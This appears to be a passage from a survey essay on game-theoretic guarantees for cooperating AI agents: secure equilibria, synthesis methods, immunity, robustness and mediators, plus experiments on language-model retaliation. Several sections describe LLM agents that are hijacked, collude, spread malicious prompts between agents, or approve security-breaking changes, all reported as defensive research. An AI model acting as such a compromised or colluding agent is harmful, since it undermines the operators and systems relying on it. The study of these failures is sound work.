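| 3 | as in round 2 | stay at v₀, or go from v₀ to v₃, only finitely often | both |

In round 2, agent 2 may still send the token to v₃ as often as it likes, since agent 1 might move it on to v₄, where agent 2 wins. But agent 1 has now ruled out that move in its own interest, so the token could move between v₀ and v₃ forever, and agent 1 would lose even though both assumptions hold. Once round 3 includes agent 1's restriction, sending the token to v₃ can no longer help agent 2, so agent 2 must eventually stop doing so. It then has to send the token to v₁, and agent 1 eventually sends it on to v₅.

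The result leaves the agents a lot of freedom. Agent 2 can wait at v₀ for a thousand turns, and agent 1 can send the token back from v₁ a few times, without provoking a reaction. Under a secure equilibrium built around one agreed path, either could count as a breach.

### Why a harmful deviation defeats itself

Suppose agent 1 uses a strategy that guarantees χ₁, while agent 2 plays any strategy. If agent 1 loses, agent 2 must have broken ψ₂, because χ₁ requires φ₁ whenever ψ₂ holds. It remains to show that agent 2 has also lost.

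This follows because the algorithm adds a restriction to ψ₂ only if violating it would make agent 2 fail at φ₂ when agent 1 keeps ψ₁. Nayak and Schmuck prove by induction that this holds in every round, using permissiveness each time. So as long as agent 1 keeps ψ₁, as χ₁ requires, agent 2 fails at φ₂ if it breaks ψ₂.

In the example, agent 2 would do just as well at v₄, where agent 1 loses, but only agent 1 can send the token there. Agent 2 can harm agent 1 only by keeping the token away from v₁. That makes agent 2 lose too, which deters it even if agent 1 never notices.

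Agent 1's strategy is still retaliating in the formal sense, since agent 2 loses whenever agent 1 does. Every winning secure equilibrium between two agents has this property. But agent 2 now loses because of its own move rather than a hostile reply.

### Mutual review falls outside the method

The algorithm finds nothing in the mutual-review game, even though the game looks like a natural candidate. In round 1, neither agent can guarantee its own objective, because the other can always refuse. Step 3 then determines what agent 1 must avoid doing to have a chance of getting its changes approved infinitely often. Agent 1 doesn't have to avoid anything, because if agent 2 always approves, agent 1 wins whether it approves, refuses or alternates. So "true" already meets all three requirements for ψ₁.

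The detailed procedure for Büchi objectives gives the same result. No edge leads to a vertex from which agent 1's goal is out of reach, and agent 2 can steer the token to agent 1's target from anywhere, so agent 1 is not required to make progress either. By symmetry, ψ₂ is also "true". Since nothing has changed from the start, the algorithm stops after one round without a solution.

Yet suitable specifications exist. Let χ₁ require that agent 2 approves infinitely often, or else that approvals stop and agent 1 gave the last one. Let χ₂ be the same with the agents swapped. An agent can guarantee its specification by approving at its first turn and then copying the other agent, because if the other stops approving, the copying agent gives the last approval. Both specifications hold only if both agents approve infinitely often, because the agents can't both have given the last approval. The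 specifications are also secure. If agent 2 wins while agent 1 copies, approvals never stop, so agent 2 must approve infinitely often and agent 1 wins too.

These specifications restore the retaliation. Under χ₁, agent 1 may not keep approving forever once agent 2 has stopped. The algorithm can't produce such a rule because it derives each agent's duties entirely from that agent's own objective, and agent 1's approvals affect only agent 2's objective.

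The method therefore suits games in which an agent does what the others need simply by not ruining its own chances. Examples are games with shared dead ends, or with shared resources that any agent can wreck for everyone. The method doesn't suit exchanges of favours, where each agent needs something the other can withhold without hurting its own chances. Much of the cooperation people want between AI agents with different owners is probably an exchange of favours.

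A related method gives up security to handle exchanges of favours. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) uses specifications of the same form but lets each component place requirements on the other. In its factory example, two robots collect raw material from the same cell, and the first can't do its job if the second parks there. The first robot therefore requires the second to keep leaving the cell, and the components negotiate until their requirements are compatible. The negotiation always terminates, and it finds a contract whenever some joint behaviour satisfies both objectives.

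In mutual review, this approach would require each agent to approve infinitely often. Both would win, but each would have to keep approving even if the other stopped. A designer can accept that weakness only if they control both agents.

### Assuming only that agents avoid bad strategies

Nayak and Schmuck's method needs the other side to implement a particular specification. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) makes a weaker assumption, that the other agents don't play strategies that are plainly worse for themselves. One strategy dominates another if it wins against everything the other strategy wins against, and against at least one more behaviour of the other agents. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Assume-admissible synthesis looks for an admissible strategy for each agent that wins against all admissible strategies of the others.

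The main example is an operating-system scheduler and a device driver that requests two tasks. The scheduler must run the first task within three rounds of a request for it, run the second exactly three rounds after a request for it, and never run both at once. The driver must request each task infinitely often, but may not repeat a request before the scheduler has granted it. Neither side can guarantee its objective alone, because the scheduler can defeat the driver by never running anything, and the driver can defeat the scheduler by constantly requesting both tasks.

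Secure equilibria permit an absurd solution here. The two programs follow one fixed sequence of requests and grants, and if either sees anything else, the scheduler stops scheduling and the driver floods it with requests. An assume-admissible scheduler instead handles every pattern of requests a sensible driver might produce. Brenguier and colleagues prove that developers can choose their strategies independently, as in Nayak and Schmuck's method. They also prove the stronger result that if any group of agents switches to other admissible strategies, the remaining agents still win. Deciding whether a solution exists takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives.

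The assumption suits AI agents from different companies because it requires nothing of a rival's developer except that the rival's agent pursue its known objective competently. But it can be too weak to help, and in the mutual-review game it excludes no behaviour. Even refusing everything, which seems a poor strategy for agent 2, does better than copying against an agent 1 that approves forever if agent 2's first move is a refusal and refuses forever otherwise. Such a partner would be perverse, but because it is possible, copying doesn't dominate refusal. A similar partner exists for any two strategies that behave differently, so every strategy is admissible. Each agent would therefore have to win against every possible opponent, which neither can do.

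The six-vertex example has no assume-admissible solution either, as Nayak and Schmuck point out. Agent 2 can always send the token to v₃, relying on agent 1 to move it on to v₄, and no other strategy dominates this one. But agent 1's only admissible strategy sends the token back to v₀, so the token moves back and forth forever. Nayak and Schmuck's algorithm succeeds because it works in rounds, using agent 1's restriction to derive agent 2's, whereas assume-admissible synthesis removes dominated strategies only once. Neither method is stronger overall, since some other games can be solved only by assume-admissible synthesis.

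### Rational synthesis

Rational synthesis makes the more familiar assumption that the other agents will settle into an equilibrium, usually a Nash equilibrium. Brenguier and colleagues describe its two main versions for a game in which one agent is the system being designed and the rest are its environment. In the existential version, the designer looks for a strategy for the system and an equilibrium among the others in which the system wins, assuming that the others will adopt the proposed equilibrium. In the universal version, the system's strategy must win in every equilibrium the others might reach.

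Research on the cooperative version continues. In *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, Bhaduri (2025) adds two quality requirements for equilibria in games with simultaneous moves. The first is that at least a given number of agents win in a Nash equilibrium, and the second is that no other play would let all the same agents win along with at least one more. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time for Büchi objectives, but the first is NP-complete for safety objectives.

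These requirements improve the outcome but do not make it more secure. In the mutual-review game, everyone wins when both agents always approve, so that profile meets both requirements even though it is insecure.

Universal rational synthesis does better on this game. Suppose agent 1 is the system and copies agent 2. Agent 2 can then win by approving, so it wins in every equilibrium, which means that agent 1 approves infinitely often. Since agent 1 only copies, agent 2 must also approve infinitely often. Agent 1's developer gets a working program without asking agent 2's developer for anything, provided that agent 2 really wants its changes approved. This solution also relies on retaliation. In the scheduler example, however, the brittle scheduler that stops at the first surprise also counts as a universal solution, so universal synthesis does not prevent overreaction.

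### Computation and experiments

Nayak and Schmuck's basic algorithm may never stop. Each round can produce assumptions that can't be written as a parity objective on the current graph, so the next round may need a larger graph. The set of allowed plays shrinks each round, but it can keep shrinking forever because it can be infinite.

They therefore give a second version that keeps only two kinds of rule, "never take this edge" and "take this edge only finitely often". A finite graph allows finitely many such rules, so with k agents and |E| edges the process ends within 2k|E| rounds. For a graph with |V| vertices and d priorities, the total time is of order

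k² |E| × (2|V| + 2|E|)^(d+2),

which is exponential in d. Nothing is lost for objectives that require the token to settle in a target region eventually, as in the six-vertex example.

For other objectives, this version can miss solutions because it drops every duty to make progress. Suppose agent 1 decides at each of its turns whether to run a test suite, and both agents want the tests to run infinitely often. The basic algorithm finds a solution by giving agent 1 the duty to keep running them. The second version discards this duty, finds no other restriction to add, and stops without a solution. This is a serious limitation for AI agents because their useful obligations are often to keep doing something.

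Both versions can accommodate outsiders. A designer can add a hostile environment as another player with the objective "true", which any behavior satisfies. If no arrangement lets every agent win, some can still look for specifications that protect their own group, treating the other agents as part of the environment.

Nayak and Schmuck report no experiments, saying only that the second version solves the games in their paper and a mutual-exclusion protocol. The practical evidence comes from related methods. On standard synthesis benchmarks, Anand, Mallik and colleagues' tool for computing assumptions was faster than existing approaches and produced better assumptions. The negotiation method for cooperating components outperformed a leading tool on robot motion planning.

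Later work follows the same pattern. Nayak's doctoral thesis, *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), presents the approach for rational players under the name "rationally contracted specifications", but its experiments on multi-agent cooperation involve players who are cooperative from the start. These experiments include a factory benchmark and human-robot tasks in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two players must prepare dishes together.

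*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends flexible strategies to games in which players move simultaneously. In its example, a robot must enter a marked cell alone while a second robot moves at the same time. The second robot can block any fixed choice, so the first has to randomise, and the template specifies only which moves need a positive probability. A prototype successfully combined the templates for several objectives in many benchmark cases. But the method constructs strategies for one player against an opponent, so it doesn't yet give secure equilibria for agents that move simultaneously.

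### Who has to adopt the specification

The proposal assumes a designer with authority over every component. Nayak and Schmuck state this explicitly and argue that a computer system, unlike a human, can be built to respect whatever specification its designer chooses. The assumption is reasonable for a factory in which one firm generates all the controllers from their specifications. It's a stronger assumption for agents based on language models, because developers train and test their behaviour but can't derive it from a formula.

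With two agents, adoption by one side still has some value. If agent 1 guarantees χ₁ and agent 2's developer ignores χ₂, the proof shows that agent 2 can't win while agent 1 loses, although both may lose, as in any secure equilibrium. With three agents, even this guarantee can fail, because agent 1 no longer has to meet φ₁ once any other agent breaks its assumption. If agent 3 ignores its specification, agent 2 may therefore be able to harm agent 1 and still win.

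## The case for protection that does not depend on the deviator's goals

Secure equilibria give no protection against an agent that harms others even when doing so also harms itself. Even an agent whose owner is not hostile may do this if an attacker has taken it over or its software is faulty. Some engineers therefore prefer guarantees that hold whatever a deviator wants. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots controlled by large AI models, recommends that designers of robot teams assume by default that some members are Byzantine, for example because they have been hijacked or are colluding.

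### Winning whatever the others do

The simplest such guarantee is a strategy that meets its owner's objective whatever the other agents do. For example, the dam that must never flood can release water whenever the level is high. An agent with such a strategy doesn't need to know the others' objectives, watch what they do or retaliate, and the strategy works even if they all collude.

However, this standard rejects many games in which cooperation would be easy. Mutual review is one of them, since both agents can win together but neither can force a win. A designer who insists on a worst-case guarantee could give agent 1 a more modest objective, such as never approving an unverified change. Agent 1 can guarantee this by refusing every change it can't verify, but that doesn't help get its own changes approved.

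The designer could also change the game so that no agent depends on any single other agent. Suppose four agents review each other's work, and a change needs approval from two of its three reviewers. If the agents normally approve sound changes, one that starts refusing everything can't block anyone's sound changes, but two can. This protects against one deviator of any kind, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee but stronger than what is possible with only two agents.

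### Immunity and robustness

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, gave a general definition of this limited protection. A strategy profile is t-immune if no group of up to t players can lower anyone else's payoff by deviating. Write σ for the profile, T for the group, τ for its new strategies and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then t-immunity requires

uᵢ(σ outside T, τ inside T) ≥ uᵢ(σ)

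for every group T of at most t players, every τ and every player i outside T. The four reviewers' profile is 1-immune. If all n players win, (n − 1)-immunity means that each has a strategy that wins against everything, so the worst-case standard is the extreme case.

File-sharing networks such as Gnutella partly motivated Abraham and colleagues. Users could download files whether or not they shared any, and sharing used bandwidth and risked a lawsuit, so a standard model predicts that nobody would share. Almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 percent of sharing machines supplied nearly half of all responses. Perhaps their owners enjoyed providing music to everyone else. Abraham and colleagues conclude that designers of large systems should expect some participants to have goals that nobody anticipated.

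Immunity protects bystanders but doesn't stop players from gaining by deviating. A separate condition, k-resilience, requires that no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain when the coalition deviates. A profile is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and no coalition of up to k players can gain, even with the help of up to t others who behave arbitrarily. A Nash equilibrium is a (1,0)-robust profile.

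*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) uses a bargaining game to show that resilience does not imply immunity. If everyone stays at the table, each player gets 2. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But it isn't 1-immune, because if one player leaves, the payoff to each of the others falls from 2 to 0.

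Staying at the table is also a secure equilibrium, since a player who leaves lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1. A secure equilibrium allows a deviation that harms others if the deviator also loses, however small its loss and however large the harm. Here, leaving lowers every other player's payoff by 2. Immunity rules out such harm. Any Nash equilibrium that is 1-immune is also secure, because no single player's deviation harms any other player.

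The stricter condition doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes. In the two-agent review game, the only 1-immune profiles are those in which both agents lose.

*Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) uses robustness to address two weaknesses of Nash and secure equilibria in games on graphs. These equilibria offer no guarantee when several players deviate together, which can easily happen if one person controls both a laptop and a phone on the same network. Players who punish a deviator may also ignore the effect on others, so one faulty device can block a whole protocol. The copying agents have the second weakness, since one mistaken refusal ends all approvals.

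Brenguier also allows partial immunity, in which deviators can lower another player's payoff by at most r. Suppose each of eleven agents sends its changes to the other ten in rotation, and its payoff is the long-run share that they approve. If all agents approve everything and then one starts refusing every change, each of the others loses a tenth of its approvals. The original strategy profile is therefore immune to one deviator up to a loss of 0.1, and this doesn't require anyone to retaliate or notice the refusals. When payoffs are long-run averages, deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete if strategies don't use randomness. The problem is undecidable if strategies can use both randomness and memory, but this is already true of plain Nash equilibria with three players.

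### Replacing a trusted mediator

Robust equilibria are guaranteed to exist only when there is a single selfish deviator. They are easier to find if the players can consult a mediator, a trusted party that collects their messages and sends back advice. Halpern's example is the problem of the treacherous generals. A general must tell the soldiers to attack or retreat, and up to t of the group, possibly including the general, are traitors. The loyal members must all make the same decision, and must follow the general if the general is loyal. This is trivial with a mediator, who can pass the general's order to everyone. Without one, a disloyal general can give different soldiers different orders.

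AI agents from rival companies may not have a mediator they all trust. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out when n players can get the same result as they would with a mediator just by sending each other messages. The answer depends partly on whether the players have a punishment strategy, meaning one that leaves everyone worse off than in the equilibrium even if up to k + t players don't use it.

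| What the players have | Players required | Minimum when k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| private channels between each pair | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| the same, plus a punishment strategy and known payoffs | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| broadcast channels, if a tiny gain from deviating is acceptable | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| cryptography, with the same allowance | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys, with the same allowance | n > k + t | 3 |

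Abraham and colleagues prove that the first four limits are tight, meaning that with fewer players, messages can't replace the mediator in some games under the same conditions, though they may in others.

Secret sharing, a technique these protocols build on, helps explain the numbers in the first two rows. To share a secret number, a dealer picks a random curve whose value at zero is the secret and gives each player one point on it. With k = t = 1, the curve is a parabola, so any three points determine it, but two players who collude learn nothing about the secret from theirs. When the players later pool their points to recover the secret, one selfish player and one faulty player may both lie about theirs.

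- **Seven players.** The five honest points all lie on the true parabola. A false one can pass through at most two honest points and the two false ones, which makes four. The true parabola always fits more points, so the lies have no effect.
- **Six players.** Now only four points are certain to be honest, and a false parabola can also fit four. The players therefore accept only a parabola that fits at least five. If one player lies, the true parabola still passes. If both lie, none does, so everyone knows that somebody cheated and the players can carry out the punishment.
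- **Five players.** The same rule would accept a parabola that fits four points, and a false one can do that. The liars can make the others accept a wrong secret.

Seven players can correct the lies, but six can only be sure of detecting them, so a group of six also needs a threat to deter lying. The threat reduces the number of players required by one for each potential colluder, but by none for each player who may behave arbitrarily, because punishment deters only players who care about their payoffs. Even in this worst-case theory, protection requires fewer players when the group knows what some of the deviators want.

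Relying on the threat of punishment can also make protocols take longer. Abraham and colleagues prove that between the two limits, no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for every game, because at some point the punishment stops being effective. The protocols that do work have a finite expected number of rounds but no maximum.

All these results assume that messages arrive in synchronised rounds. Without synchronised rounds, the construction in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) needs n > 3k + 4t, or eight players in the example. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results shift the players' trust from the mediator to channels that nobody can intercept, or to whoever runs the directory of keys.

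The results also don't apply directly to the review game. They cover games in which the players talk and then each act once, at the same time, with a mediator that only gives advice. In the review game, agent 1 needs agent 2's approval, which talking cannot replace.

### The reply from those who prefer equilibria

Supporters of equilibrium notions answer that worst-case protection is often impossible, or possible only with a third party that the agents don't have. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Charlie each have endless items to exchange with the other two. No protocol can protect Bob from every behaviour. If he trades with Alice directly, she can accept an item and then stop sending hers. If they trade through Charlie, Charlie can side with Alice.

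But if Charlie does so, Bob can stop trading with both of them. Charlie would lose her exchanges with Bob and gain nothing, so a self-interested Charlie has no reason to help Alice cheat. The paper therefore treats the protocol as reasonably safe, and uses strong secure equilibria to extend the argument to coalitions in general.

Resilience can also be impossible, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. From mutual defection, the pair gains by switching together, and from every other outcome, at least one player gains by switching alone. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, instead look for a joint strategy that minimises the largest average gain any coalition can get by deviating. Such a strategy always exists. It limits the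 incentive to deviate when that incentive can't be eliminated, much as Brenguier's partial immunity limits harm.

The reply is convincing when the agents' objectives are known and complete. But Charlie's honesty depends on her having no other source of reward. The argument fails if Alice can offer Charlie a reward outside the game worth more to her than her trade with Bob, or if Charlie malfunctions. Where extra agents are inexpensive, as with code reviewers, it seems better to use them to get some immunity than to rely entirely on motives.

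### Fault tolerance among AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to agents based on large language models. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer the same question and revise their answers after seeing their neighbours'. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours', then discards up to F of the worst answers that score below its own. For this to work, the network must be connected well enough that, of any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group.

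The test used four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 commonsense questions with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under an earlier method that relies on self-reported confidence, but stayed at 69.5% under the new method. The samples are small, but the result is close to immunity in practice, since the adversary barely affected the others. The protection depends on how well each agent can judge an answer, which is harder in code review than for questions with one correct answer.

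Immunity also requires a limit on how many agents can go wrong. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical fault tolerance assumes a fixed, known number of faulty agents, but a malicious prompt can spread from one language-model agent to another. Agents may also fail together without any attack. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of decentralised markets for AI agents, that agents with the same models, prompts or tools can make the same errors, so more of them can fail than the system was designed to tolerate.

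He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, analyse a case very similar to code review. Several AI validators follow the voting rules exactly but approve a proposed change that breaks a computer system's security boundary. He and Yu therefore add a separate limit on how many rule-following validators may wrongly approve the same change. By their analysis, adding agents improves safety only if it makes such shared errors less likely, and different model names or providers don't prove that it does. In the four-agent review game, likewise, two reviewers that make the same mistake are enough to merge a harmful change, even though neither has deviated.

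Preparing agents for the worst case can also make them cooperate less. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to settle on one number, where no agent had a stake in which number the group chose. Even without adversaries, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid agreement. In these adversary-free runs, the larger of the two models reached valid agreement 75.4% of the time when the prompt didn't mention adversaries and 59.1% when it warned that there might be some. Real adversaries mostly caused groups to stall and rarely led them to agree on an invalid number. Both models were small, so stronger ones may well do better.

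## Whether the guarantee holds when agents cannot retaliate

Worst-case protection often requires extra agents, a mediator or a more modest objective. Secure equilibria can do without these because each agent is protected by its ability to retaliate against the others, so an agent that cannot retaliate usually has no protection.

When neither player can win alone, the players stay on their agreed path because each threatens to block the other's goal if the other deviates. Without that threat, a player may be able to leave the path and harm the other without making itself worse off.

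### Taking away the power to refuse

Suppose the platform in the mutual-review example makes agent 1 approve every change automatically. The operator might do this to speed up the work, or a developer might get the same result by training agent 1 to be so obliging that it never refuses. The only change to the game graph is the removal of agent 1's two refusal edges.

Agent 2 now wins whatever it does, because agent 1's approvals never stop. It can refuse all of agent 1's changes, which keeps its own payoff at 1 and lowers agent 1's from 1 to 0. Agent 1 could have protected itself in the original game by copying agent 2, but no strategy protects it here. Every vertex is in W₀₁, the set from which agent 2 can guarantee that it wins and agent 1 loses, so the only secure payoff is (0, 1).

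Agent 2 has the same goals as before but no longer depends on agent 1. Brice models a completely untrusted participant as a player who always wins and so has nothing to lose by joining an attack. Automatic approval puts agent 2 in the same position, even if its owner has no hostile intentions. External punishment could make cooperation secure again.

A limited power to refuse is sometimes enough to secure cooperation. Suppose agent 1 may refuse changes, but never a hundred times in a row. If agent 2 needs only infinitely many approvals, it still gets them, so this power is no better than automatic approval. But if each agent's payoff is the long-run share of its changes that the other approves, agent 1 can copy agent 2's refusals except when the rule forces it to approve. Each forced approval comes after 99 copied refusals, so agent 2 loses at least 99% as much as it takes from agent 1, and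 cooperation is secure.

### A game in which both could win but neither does

An agent can also lose its power to retaliate by cooperating. In the first example in the 2005 version of Chatterjee and colleagues' paper, player 1 can either quit, in which case both players lose, or pass the token to player 2. Player 2 then sends it either to a shared target, where both players win, or to a private target, where only player 2 wins. Similarly, agent 1 might hand over a component that agent 2 needs, and agent 2 might then decide whether to merge agent 1's change as well.

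| Player 1 | Player 2's plan | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium | Secure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | private target | (0, 1) | yes | no, player 1 loses anyway and can make player 2 lose by quitting |
| passes | shared target | (1, 1) | yes | no, player 2 can choose the private target and still win |
| quits | private target | (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| quits | shared target | (0, 0) | no, player 1 would win by passing | no |

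The last of the four profiles is not a Nash equilibrium, although Chatterjee and colleagues write that all four are. They are right that (0, 0) is the only secure payoff, and they conclude that "the only rational behavior for both players is to deny each other's objectives".

Player 2 loses here because player 1 can't hold it to the shared target. Once player 2 has the token, it can win without player 1. If player 2 could win only at the shared target, choosing the private one would make it lose too, and (1, 1) would be secure. An agent can therefore benefit from being easier to punish, so its owner may have a reason to give other agents some power over it.

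Repeating the game also solves the problem. Suppose the token returns to player 1 after every round, and each player needs to win infinitely many rounds. Player 1 can pass the token until player 2 has chosen the private target ten times in a row, then quit every later round. Player 2 can then win infinitely many rounds only by choosing the shared target infinitely often, in which case player 1 also wins infinitely many rounds.

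Brice gives two everyday examples of repetition keeping agents honest. Traders on a peer-to-peer network stay honest because they need a good reputation for their next exchange. A ride-sharing company can act as an intermediary between drivers and travellers who don't particularly trust it, because they know it would lose their future business if it cheated.

### A test for secure cooperation

A two-player game has a winning secure equilibrium exactly when it has a path on which both players win and where, at every vertex, each player can enforce "if I lose, you lose" without the other's help. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues amounts to checking for such a path. For reachability and safety objectives, the vertices must also record which targets or bad vertices the token has already visited.

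Checking the condition only at the starting vertex isn't enough. In the one-off game, player 1 can enforce it there by quitting, but loses that ability after passing the token. In the automatic-approval game, agent 1 cannot enforce the condition at any vertex.

An agent that needs the other's cooperation can pass the test in two ways. It may be able to withhold something the other needs, as in the original mutual-review game. Or the harmful move may break the other agent's own specification, as when a process enters a critical section that is already in use.

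A designer may prefer self-defeating harm, since it doesn't depend on the victim's vigilance or resolve. But it depends on what the deviator wants, and a designer usually can't control what another company's agent wants. The power to withhold is easier to arrange, because a platform can let each agent refuse and give the other agent no way around the refusal.

### Whether the threats are credible

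An agent that is able to retaliate may be unwilling to do so. To exclude non-credible threats, *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* defines a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium, in which the strategies must form a secure equilibrium after every possible history.

The paper covers games in which each player wants to reach a target in as few steps as possible, and proves that every two-player game of this kind has such an equilibrium. In one example, player 1 can reach its target alone in three steps, but then player 2 never reaches its target. Player 1 can instead pass the token to player 2, who can either move it to a shared target, two steps from the start, or send it to a dead end.

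If player 2 threatens to choose the dead end, player 1 takes the three-step route. This is a secure equilibrium in which player 2 never reaches its target. The threat isn't credible, because player 2 would miss a target it could still reach if it carried the threat out. When threats must be credible, player 1 hands over the token and both players reach their targets in two steps.

Requiring threats to be credible doesn't always help. If player 1's own route also takes two steps, player 1 finishes equally fast whether it cooperates or goes alone. The adversarial tie-breaking rule makes it prefer the outcome that is worse for player 2, so it goes alone and player 2 never reaches its target. This is now the only subgame-perfect secure outcome, even though both players could have finished in two steps.

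In the mutual-review game, copying the other agent's last move fails the credibility test, but a slightly more forgiving rule passes. Under this rule, each agent refuses exactly when the other's last move was a breach, meaning a refusal that was not itself a response to a breach.

If agent 2 refuses without provocation, agent 1 refuses once in return. Agent 2 treats that refusal as deserved and approves, and both go on approving. If agent 2 instead refuses again, it commits a new breach, and agent 1 keeps refusing for as long as agent 2 does. Agent 2 therefore can't block agent 1 forever and still win. Whatever has happened so far, both agents win if they follow the rule from then on, so neither can do better by abandoning it. The profile is a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium, and each agent needs only one bit of memory to record whether the last move was a breach. Game theorists call this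 kind of rule contrite tit-for-tat.

Secure cooperation therefore doesn't require the non-credible threat, which is a flaw in simple copying. The repaired rule should work for an agent that reconsiders its plan at every step, because retaliating under that rule never hurts the agent's own objective.

However, the credibility requirement doesn't rule out mutual refusal in this game. If both agents refuse everything, neither can gain by approving at any point, so this profile is also a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium. In Brice's signing game, by contrast, never signing fails the credibility test, because once the first person has signed, the second would earn money by signing too.

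### Caution or spite

Defenders of secure equilibrium see its assumption of spite as a precaution, since a designer rarely knows which indifferent agents will do harm. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* takes a similar approach to security protocols. It treats any group of participants as a possible attacker if its members lose nothing by attacking, rather than specifying an attacker in advance.

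The same assumption can also prevent cooperation. In the one-off game with a private target, player 1 quits only if it prefers that player 2 lose. It has no need to quit as a precaution, because if it passes the token, it either wins or gets the same 0 it would get by quitting.

Precaution can justify quitting if passing the token has a downside, such as using computing time or exposing private code. Suppose a win is worth 1 to player 1, passing lowers its payoff by c, and player 2 chooses the shared target with probability p. Player 1 should pass the token if p is greater than c. Precaution also gives player 1 a reason to take its own route in the game with two equally fast routes, since that route is certain and the other depends on player 2.

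Secure equilibrium is therefore more convincing as a check on a design than as advice to the agents or a prediction of what they will do. A design that fails the check has an agent that relies on another's goodwill. The agents may still be wise to cooperate, especially if they would lose little by trying.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Whether language-model agents retaliate is an empirical question. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. The models saw the full history and knew the number of rounds.

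Affonso measured how often each model cooperated immediately after its partner had cooperated or defected, pooling rounds from all the cooperation games.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
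| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first four models behaved much like copying agents. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, so its partners had nothing to lose by defecting, and Llama 3.3 slightly rewarded defection. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and describes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 as more forgiving reciprocators. This distinction looks weak because GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, and both models played each game only once against each fixed strategy.

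These figures also don't distinguish retaliation from self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, so a model may defect after its partner does just because it no longer expects cooperation. In mutual review, however, an agent gains nothing by refusing a change.

The last round is more informative, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than 54% of rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds, while humans typically cooperate in 10% to 20%. So for some models, cooperation depended entirely on the possibility of retaliation, as in the automatic-approval game, while others still cooperated some of the time without it.

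That residual goodwill is a poor basis for a design. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and found that all of them consistently defected when each game was played only once. Cooperation also changes between model versions. In Affonso's data, it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. These models now have successors, so a designer would have to run the tests again.

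Retaliation also needs to stop when the other side makes amends. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which each agent chose an amount, and a larger amount reduced the other's profit. In round 6, the experimenters raised the opponent's amount to 5.625, and the language-model agent answered with 5.0. Under the paper's profit formula, the agent would have earned the most by choosing 4.69, so it gave up a little profit to hurt its opponent. When the opponent cut its amount to 2.5 in round 7, the agent returned to a cooperative 3.75. This shows that an agent can retaliate and then forgive, but not how often agents do so. The agent's choice in round 6 may also have been a return to ordinary competition, in which both sides would choose 5.0.

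AI models often state their threats explicitly. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an AI and a human played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could send each other messages. The AI announced tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) in about 51% of cases in both communication treatments, compared with fewer than 4% for humans. It announced grim trigger (defecting forever after one defection) in 17.2% of cases in one treatment and 1.6% in the other. Announcing a strategy helps deter defection only if the agent then follows it.

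A short program may handle retaliation better than a language model. In a repeated trust game in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), two fixed rules, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, earned an average of 1.811 and 1.782 points per round. Only two language models, Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini, earned more than both. A designer who wants dependable retaliation could therefore leave the decision to retaliate to a fixed rule and use the language model to judge the code.

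### When models pay to punish

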